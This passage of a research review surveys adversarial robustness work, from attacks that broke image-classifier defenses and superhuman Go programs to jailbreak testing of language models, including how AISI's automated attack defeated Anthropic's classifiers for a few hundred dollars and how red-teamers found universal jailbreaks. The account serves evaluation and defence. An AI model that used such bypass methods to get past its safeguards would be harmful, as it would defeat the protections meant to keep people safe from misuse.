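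Neglected subproblems can also become crowded quickly. Most of the papers in these surveys used images, but by 2025 Rando and colleagues described a field that had shifted to language models. Their review covers six research areas, including jailbreaks, prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) and attempts to build models that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes. Someone who chose language models in 2022 because few robustness researchers studied them would have had a head start, but within about three years that reason would no longer have applied.

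### How finely to divide a field

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, a forum post, recommends asking how many people are working on a particular solution as well as how many are working on the problem. For example, governments and charities spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction of that goes to preparing to feed people if a nuclear winter happens. A commenter added that effective altruism began this way, with malaria nets and schistosomiasis treatments, which were neglected even though global health was not. Similarly, defenses against attacks that nobody has specified could be neglected despite the thousands of papers on small changes to images.

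One of the post's own examples shows how this can go wrong. The post claims that only a few organisations work to preserve rainforests as a response to climate change. A commenter who knew the figures replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. Anyone who claims that part of a field is neglected has to count the people and money in that part, which is often harder than counting them for the whole field.

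Another commenter, who worked in biotechnology, was suspicious of neglected solutions to popular problems because other people may have had good reasons to pass them over. The commenter was applying to work at a company whose tests used aptamers, molecules that bind to specific other molecules. The company had almost no competition from other makers of aptamer sensors, but a great deal from other makers of laboratory tests. Customers presumably don't care which molecule a test uses, so the competition among laboratory tests is the better guide to the company's prospects.

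A commenter from 80,000 Hours pointed out that people can divide problems at any level, from international development down to malaria nets in one village. A narrow target helps someone decide what to do now, but the best solutions change too fast to base a ten- or twenty-year plan on them. The commenter thought of a cause as a cluster of solutions that share knowledge and connections, and drew the boundary wherever it helped with the decision at hand.

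With this much freedom, anyone can find a neglected part of any field, since probably nobody is studying how one obscure attack affects one obscure model. The safeguard is to compare the part's share of the field's value with its share of the researchers. If all parts are equally tractable, a part is a better choice than the field as a whole when its share of the value is greater. Suppose ten of a field's 1,000 researchers work on one part. A newcomer does as much good there as in the field at large if that part has 1% of the value, and 30 times as much if it has 30%.

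On these assumptions, no way of dividing a field can make every part of it neglected. If one part of robustness is unusually neglected, the rest must be more crowded than the field as a whole. In the second case, the other 990 researchers share the remaining 70% of the value, so a newcomer who joins them does only about 0.7 times as much good as the figure for the whole field suggests.

The calculation adds up the value of the parts, which is only roughly valid for robustness because an attacker needs only one weakness.

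It makes sense to treat a subproblem separately when there is some reason, besides how few people work on it, to think it has more than its share of the field's value. Someone who expects catastrophes to come from misuse of large language models has such a reason to treat the robustness of those models separately. They would still have to take the image researchers' work into account to the extent that its lessons carry over to text.

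It also helps to know why so few people work on a subproblem. Academics avoided very large systems because of the cost, which is no obstacle to someone whose employer has the computing power. Defenses against unrestricted attacks may have attracted few people because nobody had a promising approach. FAR.AI's researchers wanted everyone to do what they could to solve robustness within a few years, but didn't know of many neglected, tractable directions that could achieve this.

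### A survey of experts in 2025

O'Brien and colleagues divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published papers in those areas, to a survey, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated each area within them.

Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at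 least three ratings for each statement.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling models that developers don't trust | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 15 |
| Defending against poisoned training data and hidden triggers | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 36 |
| Adversarial training against undesirable outputs | 3.80 | 3.60 | 13.68 | 42 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 51 |
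| Robustness to adversarial perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 65 |
| Stopping outsiders from reconstructing or degrading a model through its inputs | 3.00 | 2.67 | 8.00 | 73 |

The highest score, 21.25, went to forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow. Monitoring AI agents came fourth with 19.70. Both scored far above jailbreaks and perturbations, although monitoring was part of Greenblatt's answer to jailbreaks.

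The ratings give some support to dividing the field, since a single score for "robustness" would have hidden the difference between two areas in the survey's robustness category. Controlling untrusted models ranked 15th overall, while robustness to perturbations ranked 65th. Carlini said in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that image perturbations were the problem the field had studied the most.

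The exact ranks mean little, however, because only three to five people rated each area in the table. If one of the four people who rated jailbreak defenses had scored it one point higher on each question, that area would have risen from 51st to joint 37th. Adversarial robustness in vision systems had its own entry but received too few ratings for a score. Answers were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favored their own subjects. They advise readers to treat the results as directional.

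The questions also don't fully match alignment researchers' concerns. A disaster that kills 100 people is far smaller than the catastrophes that worried them most, and an area could matter a lot for one and little for the other. A two-year deadline counts against research that takes longer to produce results. Because the ratings measure agreement, a score of 4 doesn't represent twice as much progress as a score of 2.

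O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask how many people or how much money each area already had. This matters less because the survey asked about the effect of a fixed sum of money, not of a percentage increase in resources. An expert who thought an area had more money than it could use should have rated its tractability low, and multiplying the result by a separate neglectedness score would have counted the crowding twice.

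But an expert who thought an area was too hard should also have rated it low. Robustness to perturbations got 3 out of 5 for tractability, and the survey can't show whether the people who rated it thought the area already had too many researchers or that $10 million wouldn't buy much progress however few researchers it had.

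## What a decade of work on image classifiers and game-playing systems achieved

Past results, like expert ratings, are a guide to what more work on robustness would achieve. For small changes to images, those results are unusually well documented, because a few researchers repeatedly re-tested other people's defenses and, from 2020, a public leaderboard recorded how well defenses performed.

### Three rounds of re-testing

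By 2017 many researchers had given up on getting networks to label adversarial examples correctly. They tried to detect them instead, so that a system could reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors described in the first seven papers to propose this. They tested them against an attacker who didn't know a detector was there, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it worked but had to develop the attack on a copy they had built themselves.

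Six of the ten defenses did much worse than their inventors believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. Against a fully informed attacker, five gave no protection, three made the attack slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

One detector was a network retrained to put adversarial examples in a separate category. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of them when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the retrained network, it succeeded every time with changes to the picture only about 10% larger. On small color photographs, about which the inventors had made no claims, the method had to reject 40% of unaltered pictures to catch 70% of adversarial ones.

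In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The defenses' creators had claimed, without a mathematical proof, that each defense could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on what the researchers named obfuscated gradients. A gradient attack has to calculate which way to change each pixel. These seven defenses made that calculation impossible, random or useless, so the attack failed even though adversarial examples still existed.

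The researchers got around the defenses with simple methods. Some defenses cleaned up the picture in a way that kept attackers from calculating how to change it. The researchers ran the cleaning step as usual but calculated the change as if the step had left the picture unaltered. When a defense added randomness, they averaged the calculation over many runs. These attacks defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly. Without the adversarial training that some inventors had added, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the defenses and to 5% and 9% for two others.

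The remaining two defenses in the sample both used adversarial training, and neither relied on obfuscated gradients. One kept 47% accuracy on small color images at the usual perturbation budget, and the other kept 15% at half that budget.

These studies changed how researchers tested their defenses. Almost no defenses came with an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defenses from ICLR and two similar conferences, taking only one where several used the same idea, and reported results for all of them. They got past all thirteen, and most were no more robust than an undefended model. Their attacks were simpler than the inventors' own and used only well-known techniques. One team of inventors never replied, and all the others agreed that the attacks worked.

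Together, the three studies bypassed 30 of the 32 defenses they covered, at least partly. None of the samples was random, so this isn't a failure rate for the whole field. Even a random sample of thirteen would leave some doubt, because if a fifth of all defenses were sound, the sample would still include no sound ones about one time in 18.

### How broken defenses passed for progress

A high measured robust accuracy can mean that the defense is strong or that the attack used to test it was weak, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

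Carlini (2020) gave two reasons in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* why poor tests were so common. Attacking a defense properly is hard, especially for people who come from machine learning and aren't used to thinking like an attacker. They also have little reason to try, because someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has a negative result, which conferences rarely accept.

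Reviewers couldn't make up for this. Each of the three big conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defenses, and too few reviewers knew how to check them. Even fairly careful reviewers can let through more broken defenses than sound ones when most submissions are broken. Suppose a conference receives 75 defenses, of which only five are sound. If reviewers accept all the sound ones and catch 90% of the rest, the conference publishes five sound defenses and seven broken ones.

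According to Carlini, reviewers also expected a defense to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. Good papers that made modest claims about a restricted attacker had trouble getting published, while any paper that claimed strong results under all of them was wrong. The thirteen defenses had failed in much the same way as those of 2018. Carlini found it most worrying that their inventors knew about this flaw and argued at length that their own defenses didn't have it.

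The idea behind a broken defense may still be useful. Tramèr and colleagues allowed that proper testing might show that some version of these techniques improves robustness.

### What did improve

Adversarial training did better than the rest because it doesn't depend on confusing the attacker. The version that kept 47% accuracy in the 2018 re-test trains a network by solving one problem inside another:

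choose the network's weights to minimize the average, over all training images, of (the largest error that any permitted change to the image can cause)

The computer estimates the largest error by attacking the network during training. In a typical recipe, it changes each pixel value by 2 (on a brightness scale of 0 to 255) in whichever direction increases the error. It repeats this ten times, keeping the total change to each value within 8, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each training step takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one.

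The main RobustBench ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and lets attacks change each pixel value by up to 8 steps, the usual limit. RobustBench also ranks models on ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and fall into a thousand categories instead of ten, with changes of up to 4 steps. The table shows each year's new record for robust accuracy, measured under the strongest reported attack, and the same model's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

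| Year | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, ordinary | ImageNet, robust | ImageNet, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% | none listed | none listed |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% | 29.2% | 62.6% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% | 38.1% | 68.5% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% | no new record | no new record |
| 2022 | no new record | no new record | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 78.6% |
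| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% | no new record | no new record |

The table ends in 2024 because, as *VanillaBench* noted in July 2026, the leaderboard had no newer models.

This progress didn't come at the expense of accuracy on unaltered pictures, which also rose. Robust models are still less accurate on those pictures than the best ordinary classifiers, but the gap has narrowed. By the figures in *VanillaBench*, the gap on CIFAR-10 was about 10 points for the robustness record holder of 2019 and about 6 points for that of 2024. On ImageNet it fell from 25 points in 2019 to 12 in 2023. Some of the gap comes from the older network designs that robustness researchers tend to use.

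Much of the later improvement came from extra data and larger networks. CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images. The 2023 record holder trained on an additional 50 million images generated by other AI models, and the 2024 record holder on 300 million. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) credits larger networks with impressive results on ImageNet.

Certified defenses are more trustworthy but weaker. The only one on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, from 2020, is proven robust on 32.2% of the test pictures. It classifies 32.6% correctly under attack, so its true robustness lies between those two figures. But it gets only 44.7% of unaltered pictures right, less than half as many as that year's record holder. Croce and colleagues mostly collect defenses without proofs, so their leaderboard is a poor guide to later certified work.

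Testing improved too. People who invented defenses still overestimated them in the same way as before, but others now had a routine for catching the mistake. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if anyone finds a better attack. In 2021 a new kind of network scored 71.3% on AutoAttack, which would have beaten that year's record by almost 5 points. Adversarial examples made for the older model it was based on cut its score to 64.2%, below the older model's own score. In 2024 a method called MeanSparse seemed to raise the record from 73.7% to 75.3%. An attack using the technique from 2018, which substitutes a simpler calculation where a defense gives the attack no useful direction, cut the figure to 73.1%.

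The gains are also narrow. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary classifier correctly classified 74% of very foggy CIFAR-10 pictures, while three adversarially trained classifiers managed between 22% and 39%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of natural damage to a picture, such as blur and noise, but robustness to tiny changes doesn't guarantee robustness to other kinds of change.

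Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 2024 record, estimated how far the same approach could go. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula of this kind to the results:

error = A ÷ (network size)^α + B ÷ (number of images)^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the error that remains however large they get. Better synthetic images reduce both B and E. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90% even with perfect synthetic images.

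In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues found that people were also about 90% accurate on the attacked pictures, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. A perfect score on this benchmark would therefore require wrong answers, so a fair measure of the remaining problem is the 16 points between 74% and 90%. Closing that gap with existing methods would take about 10^30 calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their record-setting model took a little over 10^21. Because closing the gap would take about 30 doublings of computing power, they concluded that further progress would depend on better methods.

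### Points per year and per thousand papers

The CIFAR-10 record rose by 29.7 points from 2018 to 2024, an average of 4.9 a year. It rose by 10.9 points a year until 2020 and by 2.0 a year after that. The ImageNet record rose by 7.6 points a year between 2019 and 2023, perhaps because researchers started later and could borrow methods that had worked on smaller images.

Setting the CIFAR-10 records against the rough counts of papers on adversarial examples gives a crude measure of returns to effort.

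| Period | Papers by start and end | Gain in the record | Gain per thousand papers | Gain per doubling of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | 1,000 to 3,000 | 7.0 points | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 2021 to 2023 | 3,000 to 6,000 | 4.5 points | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2023 to 2024 | 6,000 to 9,000 | 2.6 points | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The gain per thousand papers fell by three quarters, while the gain per doubling hardly changed. This is the pattern of logarithmic returns, which 80,000 Hours considers the most likely for a typical problem. Taken at face value, the table supports the view that one more robustness paper would add very little.

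The fit is probably coincidentally close, since the counts come from different sources and several are only lower limits. If 1,500 papers existed in late 2019 instead of 1,000, the first period's gain per doubling would be 7 points. The pattern also didn't continue. By September 2025 Carlini's list had almost 13,700 entries, which should have brought the record to about 76%, but the leaderboard shows no improvement. Much of the field had moved on to language models by then, so the record may have stalled from a lack of interest in the benchmark.

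Even with perfect counts, a newcomer couldn't use the ratio to estimate what one more paper would achieve. Six papers account for all the year-end CIFAR-10 records, and most of the thousands of others were about attacks, different threat models or different kinds of data. The average gain per paper therefore describes almost none of them. Some of the points also came from growth in computing power over the same period, but the ratio attributes them to researchers.

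Judged by gains in robust accuracy, the re-testing studies look worst of all. This handful of papers made no model more robust, and the accuracy they measured was lower than the published scores. Without them, the leaderboard might have filled up with defenses that didn't work, and nobody would know which of the later gains to believe.

### Superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed that a Go program can play far better than any person and still lose consistently to a program trained to beat it. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. This result weakens the hope some people had that AI systems would become robust simply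 by becoming more capable.

The attacking program is not good at Go, but it wins by luring KataGo into serious blunders, mostly with a "cyclic attack". The program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, while KataGo plays as if the ring were safe. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned the attack and could then consistently beat superhuman programs without computer help.

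KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training against the attack, but the weakness remained. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to repair it. They trained on positions that people had constructed to illustrate the attack, ran repeated rounds in which a new adversary attacked and the program learned from its defeats, and replaced the network's design. Some of these measures stopped the known attacks, but none stopped a new adversary trained against the repaired program.

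Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the cyclic attack. The defending programs had learned to handle the examples in their training without learning more generally that a ring of stones can be captured. Adam Gleave, who worked on both Go studies, had raised the same difficulty about reward models: correcting individual mistakes may not correct all the related ones. The cases differ because the new adversaries had no time limit for finding weaknesses in a program that no longer changed, whereas Ryan Greenblatt was relying on people to keep correcting the reward model. The Go results are more worrying for a monitor or a released model, which attackers can study between updates.

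Tseng and colleagues regard Go as a favorable case for defenders because the game is narrow and the programs are extremely strong on average and already learn by playing against an opponent. However, that opponent is usually a copy of the program, with the same blind spots. The researchers concluded that training needed more diversity.

Image classifiers had already given some reason to doubt that capability brings robustness. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that an adversary could often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, and described robustness as a measure of progress separate from performance. On RobustBench, an ordinary classifier gets 94.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right and 0% under attack. The 2024 record holder scores about one percentage point lower on the unaltered pictures and 74 points higher under attack.

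After KataGo, it is hard to maintain that superhuman skill on average is enough for robustness. KataGo doesn't learn from one game to the next, so it can't become suspicious of rings as a person would after losing three games to the same trick. A system that could recognize its own repeated failures and adjust might still do better, but neither Go study tested one.

### Carlini's warning

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, his 2024 talk to alignment researchers, Carlini compared himself to the ghost in *A Christmas Carol* who shows Scrooge the future. He feared they were about to repeat his field's past decade, with a harder problem and perhaps less time.

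Researchers struggled to produce defenses that worked, although Carlini thought image robustness should have been a comparatively easy subject because checking a defense is almost automatic. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce its error, and attacking it means adjusting the picture to increase the error, so anyone who can train a network can also attack it. Ordinary software has no equivalent method, and people have to find its bugs one by one.

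To illustrate the worst of the field, Carlini picked a defense from that year's meeting of a top computer security conference. The classifier got 92% of unaltered pictures right. An attack should lower a classifier's accuracy, but under the inventors' own attack it rose to 100% on the pictures tested. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

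Carlini also showed the field's best results, in a graph of the most robust CIFAR-10 models over time. In 2020 he had been fairly optimistic because the trend pointed to something like 90% by 2024. He said the field had instead "plateaued", which is slightly too harsh. The record rose by almost 8 points in those four years, closing about a third of the gap to the 90% ceiling, but the annual gain was less than a fifth of what it had been. Carlini acknowledged that the field might have chosen too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who knows everything about the model and can change any pixel.

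Carlini expected alignment researchers to have more trouble because nobody can write down a formula for a goal such as never explaining how to build a bomb. Without a formula, people can't search automatically for failures, and they may publish defenses that nobody knows how to check. Gleave asked from the audience whether text might be easier to defend than images, since an attacker can change text in far fewer ways. Carlini agreed it might, but said he could judge an image defense in two days and knew of nobody who could do that for a language model.

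Others have since drawn similar lessons. Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, warned that another decade of work might bring no meaningful progress. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) found that image classifiers were still far less robust than human vision. They suggested that getting AI systems to behave as people intend, across every possible text and image, may be even harder.

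Carlini ended by warning the audience that if they didn't learn from his field's mistakes, they would have "nothing to show for it" in ten years. His own field did have results to show, including a record that had risen from 44% to 74% and a reliable way to expose bad defenses. But his main advice, to avoid any problem that requires solving adversarial examples first, doesn't depend on how crowded the field was. He mentioned the 9,000 papers to show how much effort had failed, while many of the alignment researchers who stayed away had seen the same papers as a sign that other people were taking care of the problem.

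## What changed when the work moved to language models

In the early 2020s, a few alignment researchers began to study attacks on language models, and the companies that sold those models soon had to do the same. The alignment researchers cared more about catastrophe than most image researchers had, and the companies could spend much more. Their results are a partial test of why the older work went slowly. People with a clearer purpose should have done better if image researchers had mostly picked the wrong targets and tested their defenses badly, but they should have got stuck too if adversarial examples are just very hard to get rid of.

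### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022 Redwood Research reported on an attempt to make one small behavior extremely reliable. A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a second model, a classifier, had to block every continuation in which somebody got hurt. Redwood chose the task as practice for a time when a single bad output could be a disaster.

The team used adversarial training with people as the attackers. Contractors looked for passages that described an injury but got past the classifier, sometimes using software that suggested which words to change. The team trained the classifier on these passages, and the contractors tried again. Redwood mainly wanted to eliminate failures where the model had the knowledge to recognise the injury. A model that missed the injury in a sentence about somebody's mitochondria escaping, by contrast, might not know enough biology.

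Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the software and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. They still found failures, so the classifier was far from reliable enough for a job where one mistake would be disastrous.

Critics said that anyone could have predicted this, since hundreds or thousands of machine learning researchers had already spent almost ten years on defenses that failed. Another researcher thought that images were the wrong comparison and that the closer precedent was work at Meta and elsewhere, in which people wrote text to fool a language model and developers trained on the results. The researcher guessed that about 100 papers had done something similar before Redwood, but still considered the approach underexplored. So Redwood had entered a field of either thousands of papers or about 100, depending on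 which earlier work is considered relevant.

The critics were right that failures would remain. However, a member of the Redwood team recalled fooling one of Meta's models by hand in about ten minutes but needing the software to fool Redwood's. A supporter also argued that people should practise finding a model's bad behavior, because that skill doesn't obviously improve as models do.

### Jailbreak success rates

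Commercial chatbots soon gave attackers a more interesting target. Attacks on the models of 2024 and early 2025 often succeeded close to 100% of the time. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and the model blocked none of them.

Newer models generally resist jailbreaks better, but not all of them do. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. The table compares its scores for direct jailbreaks and for an adaptive attack.

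| Model | Direct jailbreaks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99 | 41 |
| Claude 4.5 | over 99 | 96 |
| Grok 3 | 68 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 95 | 20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | over 99 | 99 |

Gemini 3 appears about as safe as Claude 4.5 when tested only with direct jailbreaks. Image researchers had learned by 2018 that results from weak attacks can be misleading. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, scored best under the adaptive attack. It may be very robust, or its developers may have trained it against similar attacks, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

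Jailbreak scores are also less reliable than robust accuracy. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if another language model judges the answer harmful. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that many of these judges count any answer except a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. A strong attack can also fool the judge along with the model, so it gets scored as a failure. A defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge will get a nearly perfect score whether or not it works.

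### Defenses built for language models

Several defenses from 2024 worked on the model's internal activity. In one, called circuit breakers, developers trained a model so that the internal patterns that normally lead to a harmful answer no longer produced one. They hoped this would stop harmful answers however the attacker phrased the request. Rando and colleagues were skeptical because newer attacks had defeated similar methods for detecting adversarial images. By early 2025, other researchers had shown that the language-model versions couldn't reliably prevent bad behavior either.

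Anthropic took an approach closer to Redwood's and put separate classifiers around the model. One checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks rather than block every harmful answer. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of harmful questions in a subject. They reasoned that an amateur trying to make a weapon needs help with many separate steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so an attack that works only occasionally isn't much use. Greenblatt's plan for managing misuse also assumed that attackers need many answers.

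The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 180 took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a programming error that let users see a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer.

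This prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much compute, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version. They first tested it automatically, on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased compute by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

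A public challenge in February 2025 was a harder test. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack because participants learned immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try it in a laboratory, and because Anthropic didn't repair the classifiers while the challenge was running.

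Anthropic then built three new versions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared them with the older design by paying people to attack each one. They counted an attack as a serious failure of the defense if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Serious failures | Attack attempts | Computing cost, relative to older design | Real users' requests refused |
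|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| The same, with a check on the model's internal activity as the first stage | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost definitely fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the older design's failure rate, attackers would have found between three and four serious failures in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The prizes and the questions also changed between tests.

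The time attackers needed is some further evidence. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack fully broke the single classifier that read request and answer together, after 100 hours. Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two designs, but outside experts found some for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

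Successful attacks also varied in how useful they would have been to an attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack on the older design and to 49% under another. A jailbroken model can therefore give much worse answers than an unguarded one, although Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find methods that reduced accuracy less.

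### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests several leading companies' safeguards by attacking them. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but the work had become much slower. On one model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that would get help with biological misuse. On another system released six months later, the same result took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

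Most of this improvement was in a narrow area. Xander Davies, whose AISI team does the testing, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Some companies' latest models took 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others' took five hours.

The price of an attack fell again in February 2026, when AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first fully automated attack to defeat Anthropic's classifiers. On biological misuse questions not used to develop the attack, answers scored zero for technical detail without it, 26% on average with it, and 68% when it was combined with some ordinary prompting. The attack used about 660,000 queries, which cost $330. A similar attack on the classifier that screened requests to GPT-5 cost $210.

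Those prices leave out most of the difficulty a real attacker would face. AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The testers' accounts were exempt from bans, while an ordinary user who set off the classifier so often would probably lose access early. AISI concluded that companies should look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a better classifier that judges each request separately may not be enough. This supports Greenblatt's view that a company can make do with imperfect monitors if it tracks its users and bans those who abuse the system, but it is less reassuring for a company that relies on the classifier alone.

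In July 2026 FAR.AI started a public ranking of safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models with the same 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, then with 500 that experts had put together. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

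| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Timm and colleagues put the cost of a universal jailbreak for Claude at over $14,000, while AISI had broken Anthropic's classifiers for $330. The two figures involve different models and different kinds of attack. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, while AISI's attack relied entirely on such adjustments. The $14,000 is a lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by one unsophisticated method, if that method can find one at all. By the standards that image researchers adopted after 2018, a defense tested only against fixed attacks hasn't been tested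 properly. FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum and says that passing doesn't make a model secure.

Testing a defense against fixed attacks can still show that it is bad. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that all the weaknesses it found belonged to known classes of attack that other companies were already defending against.

Whether a jailbreak is universal can matter less to a government than to researchers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after someone found a way past the models' safeguards. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", as Willison noted, and said nobody had found a universal one for Mythos. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

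### Whether larger models are harder to fool

Experiments on Go had already weakened the hope that general progress would solve the robustness problem. FAR.AI tested this hope on language models using the Pythia family, which suited the test because its models share a design and training data and differ mainly in size. The researchers trained them to do simple classification tasks, such as telling spam from ordinary email. The attacker could only add a few words or symbols to the end of the text. Success was easy to measure because these additions don't change whether an email is spam.

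In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) called the results for models without special training "a mess". The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. On the spam task, attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against the smallest models and 10% against the largest. That big improvement required a model nearly 900 times the size, and on some other tasks size made little difference.

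Chance also had a large effect on robustness. FAR.AI's earlier write-up of the study, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, compared models built from copies saved at slightly different points near the end of training. The choice of copy, together with other random factors, could affect robustness more than a twofold increase in model size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase, even though the copies should have been almost interchangeable.

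Adversarial training gave clearer results. The researchers started with 2,000 ordinary examples, added 200 attacked ones in each round, and retrained the model. Larger models learned faster. On film reviews, after ten rounds, an attack three times as long as the one used in training succeeded less than 20% of the time against the larger models and about half the time against the smaller ones. The larger models also resisted a kind of attack they hadn't trained on better than the smaller ones did. Size seems to help a model learn from adversarial training more than it protects a model without it.

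Gleave found that when a developer doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed about twice as much compute to succeed equally often. But the developer was already using orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker. A large company might be able to afford that, and Gleave recommended that such companies try it. Even so, they would have to add far more compute than they forced attackers to add, and a larger model is also a more valuable target.

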